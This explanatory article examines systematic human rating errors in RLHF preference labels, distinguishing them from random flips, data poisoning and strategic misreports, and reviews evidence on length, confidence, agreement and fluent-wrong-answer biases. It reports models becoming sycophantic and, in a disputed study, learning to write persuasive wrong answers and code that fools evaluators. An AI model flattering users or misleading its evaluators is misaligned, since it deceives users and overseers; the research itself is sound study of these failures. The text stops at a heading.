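# Systematic Human Rating Errors: Why They Are Not Noise, Poisoning or Strategic Voting

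## Four ways a human preference label can be wrong

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged to be better. Developers of chat assistants collect many such labels and train language models on them, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF suits tasks for which nobody can write down what makes an answer good, but people can recognise the better of two answers.

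A human preference label can be wrong in four ways. A rater may mark the wrong answer by accident. An attacker may give false labels to damage or steer the model. A rater may mark the answer they think is worse because they expect to gain by it. Or a rater may try to choose the better answer but pick the wrong one because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with the user. This last kind is a systematic rating error, a sincere misjudgement that many raters share and that moves labels in a predictable direction. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists cognitive biases and common misconceptions among the causes of bad labels, along with inattention and time pressure.

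Researchers have developed remedies for accidental mistakes, attacks and dishonest ratings. Each remedy assumes that bad labels arise in a specific way, and it may not correct errors that arise differently.

### From labels to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a second language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. Finally, developers adjust the first model to produce answers with high rewards.

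Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how raters choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score r and sets

P(rater picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. When two answers have equal rewards, raters choose each half the time. They choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. A's reward minus B's equals the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, it tries to lower −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score.

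This procedure doesn't take into account why a rater chose an answer, so any feature of the answers that helps predict choices will earn reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users who need correcting. According to the paper, a simple rule like this accounts for a large part of the training loss at once, so training favors it.

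In the last step developers do not let the model chase reward without limit. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model, the one they started from. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each prompt, then, training maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence. This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write as

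new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines. Up to a constant, the objective is a negative multiple of the KL divergence between the new model and the right-hand side of the formula, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. A larger β means a harder push towards high reward. (Lambert derives the same result with r/β in the exponent, so that his β is the strength of the penalty.)

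Small biases in the labels matter because the formula is exponential. For any two answers, it multiplies their odds under the base model by exp(β × reward difference). Suppose the reward model scores a wrong answer 0.5 higher than a correct one. This multiplies the wrong answer's odds by about 1.6 at β = 1 and by about 7.4 at β = 4. Real training only approximates the exact solution, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, so the actual change in odds may be larger or smaller.

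### The four models

Random flips are the simplest case. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the label that a rater meant to give and reverse it with a fixed probability ε, smaller than one half. If raters mean to pick A with probability p, the dataset shows A as the winner with probability

(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p).

A rater may click the left button when she meant to click the right one. She is as likely to do this on a medical question as on a poem, because the answers don't influence the slip. If she slips with probability ε, the recorded choice probability is (1 − 2ε) times as far from 50% as the original. Slips therefore pull choice probabilities towards 50% but never past it. They are different from the randomness already in the Bradley-Terry model. With a reward difference of 1, raters choose the lesser answer 27% of the time under that model, even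 without slips. This share shrinks as the reward difference grows, while the slip rate stays the same.

A poisoned label has an author with a purpose. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an attacker inspect a dataset of N comparisons and rewrite up to εN of them at will, the labels and the compared items alike. The formal condition is only that

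the clean and the corrupted dataset differ in at most εN comparisons.

A firm might open forty accounts on a rating platform and mark down every answer that recommends a rival's product. Here ε is the share of labels the attacker can corrupt, rather than the chance that each label is flipped at random. Random flips at a rate of 5% affect all subjects equally, but an attacker who can corrupt 5% of the labels can reverse every label on one subject, if that subject makes up no more than 5% of the data.

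In a strategic misreport the rater knows her own view and reports another. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater i a reward function rᵢ of her own and assume that she cares how the trained model will behave. Her gain Jᵢ is the average reward, by her own rᵢ, of that model's behaviour. A truthful rater labels according to rᵢ. A strategic rater labels as if she had some other reward function, namely

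the r′ that maximises Jᵢ(model trained on labels from r′ together with everyone else's labels).

A rater votes strategically if, for example, she finds the balanced answer about a tax reform slightly better but always marks the partisan one, to pull the model towards her own camp. A rater who earns a bonus for agreeing with colleagues and writes down what she expects them to say also votes strategically, but for money instead of influence. A training procedure is strategyproof if no rater can raise her Jᵢ by departing from the truth. Truth here means faithfulness to the rater's own reward function, so a rater who sincerely takes a confident falsehood for the better answer counts as truthful.

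That leaves systematic rating errors. Take a pair with one correct and one wrong answer. Let q be the quality gap, the reward difference that an unbiased rater would perceive in favour of the correct answer. Let d record a difference in some surface feature, a property such as length or confidence that can vary without the answer becoming more correct: d is +1 if the correct answer is the longer one and −1 if the wrong answer is. The bias weight b measures how far the feature shifts the log-odds of the choice. The rater then picks the correct answer with probability

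σ(q + b d).

A rater with four minutes to compare two explanations of a drug interaction, and no way to check either, may well choose the longer and more confident one. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that raters who struggle to evaluate the content, or are too tired to try, may fall back on the rule that longer is better.

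Unlike a random flip, this shift depends on the answers, and it moves the choice probability across 50% when the wrong answer has the attractive feature and b is larger than q. Shapira and colleagues reach an equivalent condition for sycophancy. They define rater bias as the average log-odds with which raters prefer an answer that endorses the user's false belief to one that corrects it. In the notation above, with agreement as the surface feature, rater bias is b − q. They prove that if some Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when rater bias is positive. Because this bias averages log-odds rather than votes, a few pairs in which raters strongly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer agreement.

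Labels drawn with probability σ(q + b d) perfectly satisfy the condition about reproducing the choices, because the reward "quality plus b times the feature" explains them exactly. A reward model that predicts its raters well may therefore also have learned their mistakes. Random flips fit worse. They confine every choice probability to between ε and 1 − ε, and Chowdhury and colleagues show that the log-odds then no longer match those of the clean labels; across pairs with different gaps, no single set of scores reproduces the flipped labels' log-odds exactly.

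### Four questions about a single label

The formulas imply different answers to questions that one could, at least in principle, put to the person behind a label.

| | Would the rater repeat the label? | Would other raters share it? | Would it change if the rater had nothing to gain? | Would it change once the rater was shown the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flip | Only by chance | Only by chance | No | Yes, at once |
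| Poisoned label | Yes, if the attacker controls the account; an honest rater whose label someone altered would not | Only accounts under the same control | Yes: without a motive there is no attack | No, the attacker knows already |
| Strategic misreport | Yes, while the incentive lasts | Only raters with the same interest | Yes | No, the rater knows already |
| Systematic rating error | More often than not, where the bias outweighs the quality gap | Yes, many | No | Usually, if someone can demonstrate the mistake |

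The entries describe pure cases, but real labels mix them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), in which three people judged software that AI systems had written, gives the last column some support. Evaluators who saw evidence from the others acknowledged their errors and changed their verdicts. Those errors were mostly oversights, such as a missed bug, and a rater may defend a favourite style longer than an oversight.

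The first column is easy to overrate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking raters the same question again, since people with no real opinion tend to contradict themselves. But it also points out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look very reliable on such a test, even though their labels measure something other than what the developer intended. Consistent answers are therefore evidence against random flips, but they don't rule out the other explanations.

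### When a preference is an error

For many prompts, a preference label cannot be wrong. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with a choice between two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which depends only on what people like. Much of what raters see in ordinary answers is also a matter of taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer and another may find it too verbose. If a rater likes detail, and would still like it after thinking it over, her label is correct, even if the developer decides to serve a different audience.

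A label is wrong only relative to a standard. The clearest standard is correctness. If a rater was asked to choose the correct answer but chose a false one because it was longer, she failed the task, and comparing her label with a reference label, established by checking the answers, can reveal the error. Under a wider standard from Shah and colleagues, a judgement is wrong if people would not endorse it on deeper reflection. This standard also applies to questions with no answer key, but somebody has to do the reflecting, and two people may reach different views.

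Even with a standard, it can be hard to separate bias from quality. Shah and colleagues observe that longer answers often are more informative, so a reward model that favours length may have learned a reasonable preference for information. Useful information belongs in q, and only the effect of words that add nothing belongs in b. Whoever estimates b has to decide first what counts as quality, and a careless decision counts a legitimate preference as bias or a bias as quality. A vote for a false answer is a mistake only if the rejected answer was better, because, as Lambert stresses, the chosen answer is often merely the better of the two and both may be wrong.

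Ghafouri and colleagues add a case in which the rater has no preference to report, so the label reflects neither taste nor error. People asked to score a routine greeting still give a number. Some of these scores will behave much like random flips. Others follow cues such as surface wording or presentation order, and where many raters respond to the same cue, the labels are predictably biased, as they would be with a systematic error, even though no rater held a mistaken belief.

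### Average error and correlation

Independent rating errors cancel out only if their average is zero. People often assume that independence is enough, but they are confusing whether errors have a nonzero average with whether they are correlated, meaning that raters tend to err on the same occasions.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish systematic error from noise with a short calculation. Their hypothesis about strain among raters is still untested, but the arithmetic applies to any consistent bias. Suppose the correct probability of picking A is p, and a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose probability is higher by δ. The probability in the pooled data is then p + fδ, whether or not the raters' errors are independent. Collecting more labels brings the estimate closer to p + fδ, not to p. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the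 shift is three percentage points, and a Bradley-Terry fit converts a move from 50% to 53% into a reward difference of about 0.12.

Correlation between raters reduces how much each extra label adds. Raters who share an employer and an instruction sheet, for example, may repeat one another's judgements. The usual correction, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand raters in groups of 200 are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk picked that ρ for illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for RLHF raters. Whatever its value, correlation does not change fδ. Bias and correlation can each occur without the other. Raters who have never met can all lean towards long answers, and a team's shared mood can push its labels up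 one week and down the next with no net effect.

Correlation between labels also makes a bias harder to detect. With 1,000 independent labels split almost evenly, the share favoring one response has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a three-point shift is barely detectable. If correlation reduces the effective number of labels to 48, the standard error rises to about seven points, and the same shift is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

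The same pattern appears outside preference labels. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) explains that, in data extracted from scientific papers, other papers outvote a single misread table cell, but a unit convention that readers misread in every paper can make the wrong value the majority. Voting works when the errors are scattered. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, one evaluator erred on nearly 24% of the judgements about one system, and a majority vote of three evaluators corrected most individual errors, with around 5% remaining. According to the study, a larger panel helps provided that each member is right more than half the time.

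Some systematic errors do no harm in comparisons. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates systematic error with a measurement that is one unit too high for every item. Such an error doesn't change the order of the items. Similarly, if a rater is equally generous to both answers, the error cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. The harmful errors depend on a feature that one answer has and the other lacks.

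### Two datasets with nearly the same accuracy

An invented example shows how little we can learn from an overall error rate. Every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, with a quality gap of q = 1. The wrong answer is longer and more confident in half the pairs (d = −1), and the correct answer is in the other half (d = +1). The first group of raters has no bias and makes no slips. The second has no bias but flips 20% of its labels at random. The third makes no slips but has a bias weight of b = 1.5.

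| | Correct choices when the wrong answer is longer | Correct choices when the correct answer is longer | Correct choices overall | Reward lead of the correct answer in the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased raters | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Random flips at 20% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| Biased raters, b = 1.5 | 38% | 92% | 65% | −0.5 and 2.5 |

The formulas give σ(1 − 1.5) = 38%, σ(1 + 1.5) = 92%, and 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 64%. If a developer checked random samples of the flipped and the biased labels against reference labels, she would find both about 65% accurate. She would need to check more than ten thousand labels from each dataset to tell the two rates apart with any confidence, and the difference would still not indicate a cause.

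The rewards in the last column still differ widely. Random flips shrink the correct answer's lead but keep it positive. The bias makes the lead negative in half the pairs and inflates it in the other half, where the biased raters look more accurate than unbiased ones. When the wrong answer is longer and the base model was equally likely to give either answer, the exact solution for training with β = 4 gives the correct answer 91% of the time with the randomly flipped labels and 12% of the time with the biased labels.

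## What raters systematically get wrong, and how strong the evidence is

The last example used an invented bias weight, b = 1.5. Few researchers estimate b from real raters. More often they report how often raters chose the answer with some feature, which converts to log-odds, the same scale as b. If raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. This equals b only if the longer answers are no better on average than the shorter ones. That is hard to check because most preference datasets have no reference labels, and much of the disagreement about rating errors is about whether it is true.

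Most of the research concerns four suspected errors: favouring answers because they are long, sound confident, agree with the user, or read well despite being wrong.

### Length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, compared chosen and rejected answers in 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen ones were generally longer. They attribute this to human labellers, but people did not label all 14. The makers of one dataset replaced its preferred answers with text from GPT-4, and another takes its labels from a reward model. So a preference for longer answers is common in the data developers train on, but it is less clear how much of it comes from people.

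The skew towards longer answers is often modest. In Human-155k, a pool of preference pairs that *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines, raters chose the shorter answer in 40.3% of pairs. They chose the longer one in at most 59.7%, since the total includes pairs of equal length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a much smaller difference in its data: chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of about three words. Averages like these could hide larger, opposing preferences, for instance if raters want detail on some prompts and brevity on others.

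In *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in several languages, human raters slightly preferred longer answers, a little more than AI judges did. The preference grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The paper attributes this to the models of the time, which tended to produce gibberish when they wrote at length in these languages. If that is right, raters rewarded length less when the extra text was visibly bad.

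Leaderboards offer another way to measure the effect. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to that model. In its simplest form, their version is

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γz),

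where β is the strength of each model and z is the difference in length divided by the combined length of the two answers. Because of this division, a gap between 20 and 40 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) counts 17 times as much as a gap between 500 and 520. The weight γ plays the part of b. The full version has further terms for headers, bold text and lists.

The ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. These models are now outdated, but the votes are still evidence of how people judge answers. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis that added emojis and tone, reports coefficients of 0.2381 for length and 0.0290 for headers. In Arena's breakdown of the votes by tone, very positive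 answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Other leaderboards now make similar corrections. For example, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for length, formatting and loading time.

None of this proves that voters make mistakes about length. The formula gives each model one fixed strength, but the quality of its answers varies from prompt to prompt. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, γ will include some of the effect of quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes the answer longer and may also make it better. They call their analysis observational and say that randomised trials would be needed to settle the matter.

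Shah and colleagues observed that longer answers are often more informative, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that users sometimes explicitly ask for detail. Chosen and rejected answers can also differ in length because different models wrote them. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), short answers are more common among the rejected ones, but the rejected answers come mostly from smaller models and many of the chosen ones from large commercial models. If stronger models wrote more, a rater who ignored length would still tend to choose longer answers.

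Hu and colleagues try to separate length from information. They propose that the perceived quality of an answer depends on its "desirability", which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and its "information mass", the amount of information it contains. In one test they pasted three copies of an answer together, which tripled its length without adding information. The longer version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. But GPT-4 judged those comparisons, so the result doesn't establish how people would react.

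They also ran a study with human evaluators, which is more informative here. The evaluators first compared a test model's answers with GPT-4 reference answers averaging 364 words, then compared the same kinds of answers with GPT-4 references of similar length.

| Answers under test | Wins against the standard reference | Wins against a reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
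| GPT-4, told to be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, told to be concise | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, told to be detailed | 45.5% | 40.0% |

For GPT-4, matching the lengths nearly triples the win rate of concise answers, so the competing answer's length clearly mattered. But concise answers still lose 70% of the time, and for Qwen matching makes no real difference. The matching is coarse because the references are grouped into bands 200 words wide, so a 50-word answer may still face one three times as long. Even allowing for that, much of the concise answers' disadvantage seems to come from something other than word count. Where length did matter, the evaluators may have been right to want the information that the shorter answers left out.

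Proving that raters are wrong requires a measure of quality separate from their ratings. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) has one for clinical questions. The winning answers in its pairwise comparisons were systematically longer but not safer, and higher preference scores tended to go with lower scores on the safety-critical criteria. This is evidence of rater error in one high-stakes field, and it doesn't apply to requests for a recipe or a cover letter.

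If the whole skew in Human-155k were bias, it would amount to a weight of roughly 0.4. A bias of that size reverses a rater's choice only when the correct answer leads by less than 0.4, meaning an unbiased rater would have picked it less than 60% of the time, so most of the errors would be on close pairs. Training could still amplify the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier finding that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the preference data.

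### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of the answers instead of looking for patterns in existing labels. They put instructions in front of the prompts for the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or to sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two other instructions varied the complexity of the language. The raters, crowdworkers hired through the platform Prolific, saw only the resulting texts.

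Three groups of crowdworkers judged a total of 1,500 texts. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 for overall quality, a second marked whether it contained particular kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and how complex it was. Telling a model to sound confident might also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers estimated the true error rates by carefully annotating 300 examples for each error type themselves.

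The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, missing more in assertive texts and fewer in hesitant ones. They thought the hesitant texts contained more factual errors than texts written without any special instruction, whereas the researchers found fewer. The hesitant texts tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Random mistakes would shrink a difference between two groups of texts but not reverse it.

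Assertiveness also correlated more strongly with overall quality scores (0.68) than complexity did (0.53). Hosking and colleagues say the direction of influence is hard to determine, since raters may also perceive a good answer as assertive. The comparison of error counts is better evidence for a bias, because it includes an estimate of the right answer.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the crowdworkers' ratings in the assertiveness experiment. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers slipped in answers that belonged to a different prompt, and raters correctly scored them lower more than 97% of the time. The assertiveness experiment was separate but used a similar set-up.

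Raters made another predictable error with the misplaced answers, marking them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Neither property depends on the question above the answer, and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression that influences their other judgements. The same experiment shows why this matters for training. Refusing to answer lowered the overall quality score most when the researchers predicted it from the individual errors, while factual errors had a much lower weight.

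The main weakness is the standard of comparison. The researchers knew the hypothesis when they annotated the texts, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The raters also saw the texts two at a time but scored each one individually instead of choosing a winner. A rater who overlooks errors in confident text would probably also prefer confident text, but the experiment did not measure preferences. It used models from 2023, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models.

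### Agreement

Agreement is harder to study, since users are often right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Then they fitted the model

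P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

in which each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on how the two answers compare on that feature, and each α is the feature's weight. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. A reward model with 52 billion parameters had managed about 72% on the same data, so the 23 features capture most of what was predictable.

No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The formula includes truthfulness, so the weight on agreement compares answers that are equally truthful. That comparison relies on GPT-4's judgement of what was true, and a 2023 model may have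 missed some falsehoods.

Sharma and colleagues also tested this more directly. They took cases in which the user held a mistaken belief and paired a well-written answer that confirmed the belief with one that corrected it. Both people and reward models tended to prefer the truthful answer, but they chose the sycophantic one "a non-negligible fraction of the time". Human raters' labels therefore contain some reward for sycophancy.

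The paper is better known for its tests of chatbots. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. That figure describes an early assistant and doesn't show what caused the behaviour. The researchers tried to find the cause, with mixed results. As they selected answers more strongly for high scores from the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

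In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta used three datasets to test whether raters favour agreement where it is out of place. An AI grader identified users' claims, judged whether each was valid, and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation. In two checks, the grader matched human judgements on about 92% and 93% of examples. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

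| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

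Ties are the most common result in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer wins about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% figures are close to the length skew in Human-155k.

In HH-RLHF, much of this preference for agreement looks reasonable, since the gap is over four times as large for valid factual claims as for invalid moral ones. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, voters favoured agreement most strongly where the grader judged the user's moral claim to be wrong. The overall figures for the two datasets are nearly the same and don't show this difference. The invalid claims are the relevant ones for predicting sycophancy, because the condition that Shapira and colleagues derived concerns raters' choices when the user holds a false belief.

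Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that the annotation protocol, meaning the instructions and setting in which raters work, explains part of the contrast. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own messages, so someone who describes a quarrel with their sister may be judging a reply that takes their side. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had to imagine that they had written the request and choose the more helpful answer. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, which may have encouraged them to judge answers more critically. As the stakes of the claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

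Developers therefore can't look up a single bias weight for agreement and apply it to new data. The weight depends on who rates the answers, what they are rating and what the instructions ask of them. The datasets differ in their prompts and models as well as their protocols, so comparing them doesn't show how much each factor contributes. Separating these factors would require giving the same pairs to raters under different instructions. People could also dispute which moral claims are invalid. Some of the detailed figures may be unstable, because the study reports results for any category with more than 100 comparisons.

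A similar problem appeared in a deployed product in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised and agreed with almost anything. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was wrong with the model's behaviour, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

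OpenAI was explaining its own failure, and it did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its explanation fits the Chatbot Arena results, since in both cases users were rating replies to their own prompts, but it is weaker evidence about paid raters. If OpenAI is right, its main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy.

### Fluent wrong answers

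Most of the studies above lack an answer key to check raters against. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks that have one. The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A model picked one of two answers and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests.

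Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students with Python experience for the programming task. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions, such as $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task. Each judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

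RLHF barely improved correctness, but human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, rose much more.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF | All judgements in error, before RLHF | All judgements in error, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
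| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The increases the paper highlights, 24.1 and 18.3, are percentage points. Error rates rose for most evaluators, including 71% and 76% in the two reading set-ups and 90% in programming. Evaluators did not try less hard. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the later model's work.

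The outputs suggest why people accepted them. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which was easy to catch. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

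Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. While trying to extend the work, they found what they regard as major bugs in its code.

Their most serious objection concerns missing text. During training on the reading task, neither reward model received the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was right and could reward an argument only for how plausible it sounded. The model in training received only the opening of the passage. Using GPT-4o as a judge, Chandna and colleagues estimated that between 86% and 89% of these extracts did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Without that information, the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it could learn to guess and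 then argue well. In the reruns, it ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original code, reward again rose during training while accuracy slipped. Next they gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and revised the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from about 49% to about 72%, and reward no longer increased at its expense.

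In a further run, the researchers cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy dropped back to near chance, yet the original pattern did not return. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but it doesn't fully explain why the original model learned to mislead its reward model. The original model or prompts must have played some part.

The reanalysis corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators, as its authors acknowledge. In programming they found milder faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result, and they accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

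Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, so a reward model that doesn't see the passage imitates realistic supervision. They added that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues answered that Wen and colleagues' paper mentions none of these choices, and that the judges in the earlier study the design draws on had other aids, such as a tool that verified quotations.

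On the main dispute, the critics have the stronger case for the reading task. A reward model that never sees the passage poorly represents a rater who has three minutes with it, and the result changed when the critics fixed the setup. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that standard RLHF makes models more misleading.

The objections concern how the model came to write persuasive wrong answers and don't affect the evidence of how people judged them. On the same questions, and with both outputs wrong, evaluators accepted one model's answers far more often than the other's. Before RLHF, they did little better than chance on the reading task, as one would expect from people without time to read the passage. With the more persuasive answers and the task-specific reward, 58.5% of their judgements were wrong, compared with the 50% expected if they had been unsure and guessing. The answers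 were leading them towards the wrong judgement, even though they had a financial incentive to judge correctly.

Summaries provide a different kind of evidence. A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it, so one unsupported sentence should fail it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that raters accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported. If a summary has two supported sentences and one unsupported one, the strict rule gives it 0 and the average gives it 0.67. A rater who goes by overall impression may well call it faithful.

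Zhang and colleagues tested this on four collections of human-labelled summaries. Five AI judges rated each sentence separately, and the researchers compared the human label for the whole summary with the lowest and the average sentence rating. The human labels correlated better with the average than with the lowest rating for all five judges in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. The AI judges' own mistakes could produce the same pattern, because a single mistake affects the lowest rating more than the average. The researchers therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and found that the judges' error rates were low enough for the test to remain valid.

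In 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful, depending on the collection, all five judges flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. A human annotator reviewed 78 flagged sentences from these summaries and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful, so people had approved summaries with real errors in them. The sample is small, though, and some of the errors were fragments of website text that had ended up in the summaries.

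This habit of averaging could connect raters' acceptance of fluent errors with their preference for length. If a true sentence scores 1 and a false one scores 0, an answer with one false sentence in three averages 0.67, while an answer with one in ten averages 0.9. If raters judge long answers the way they judge summaries, adding true but unnecessary sentences would make a false one easier to accept. Nobody has yet tested this on preference labels.

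### Which error has the best support

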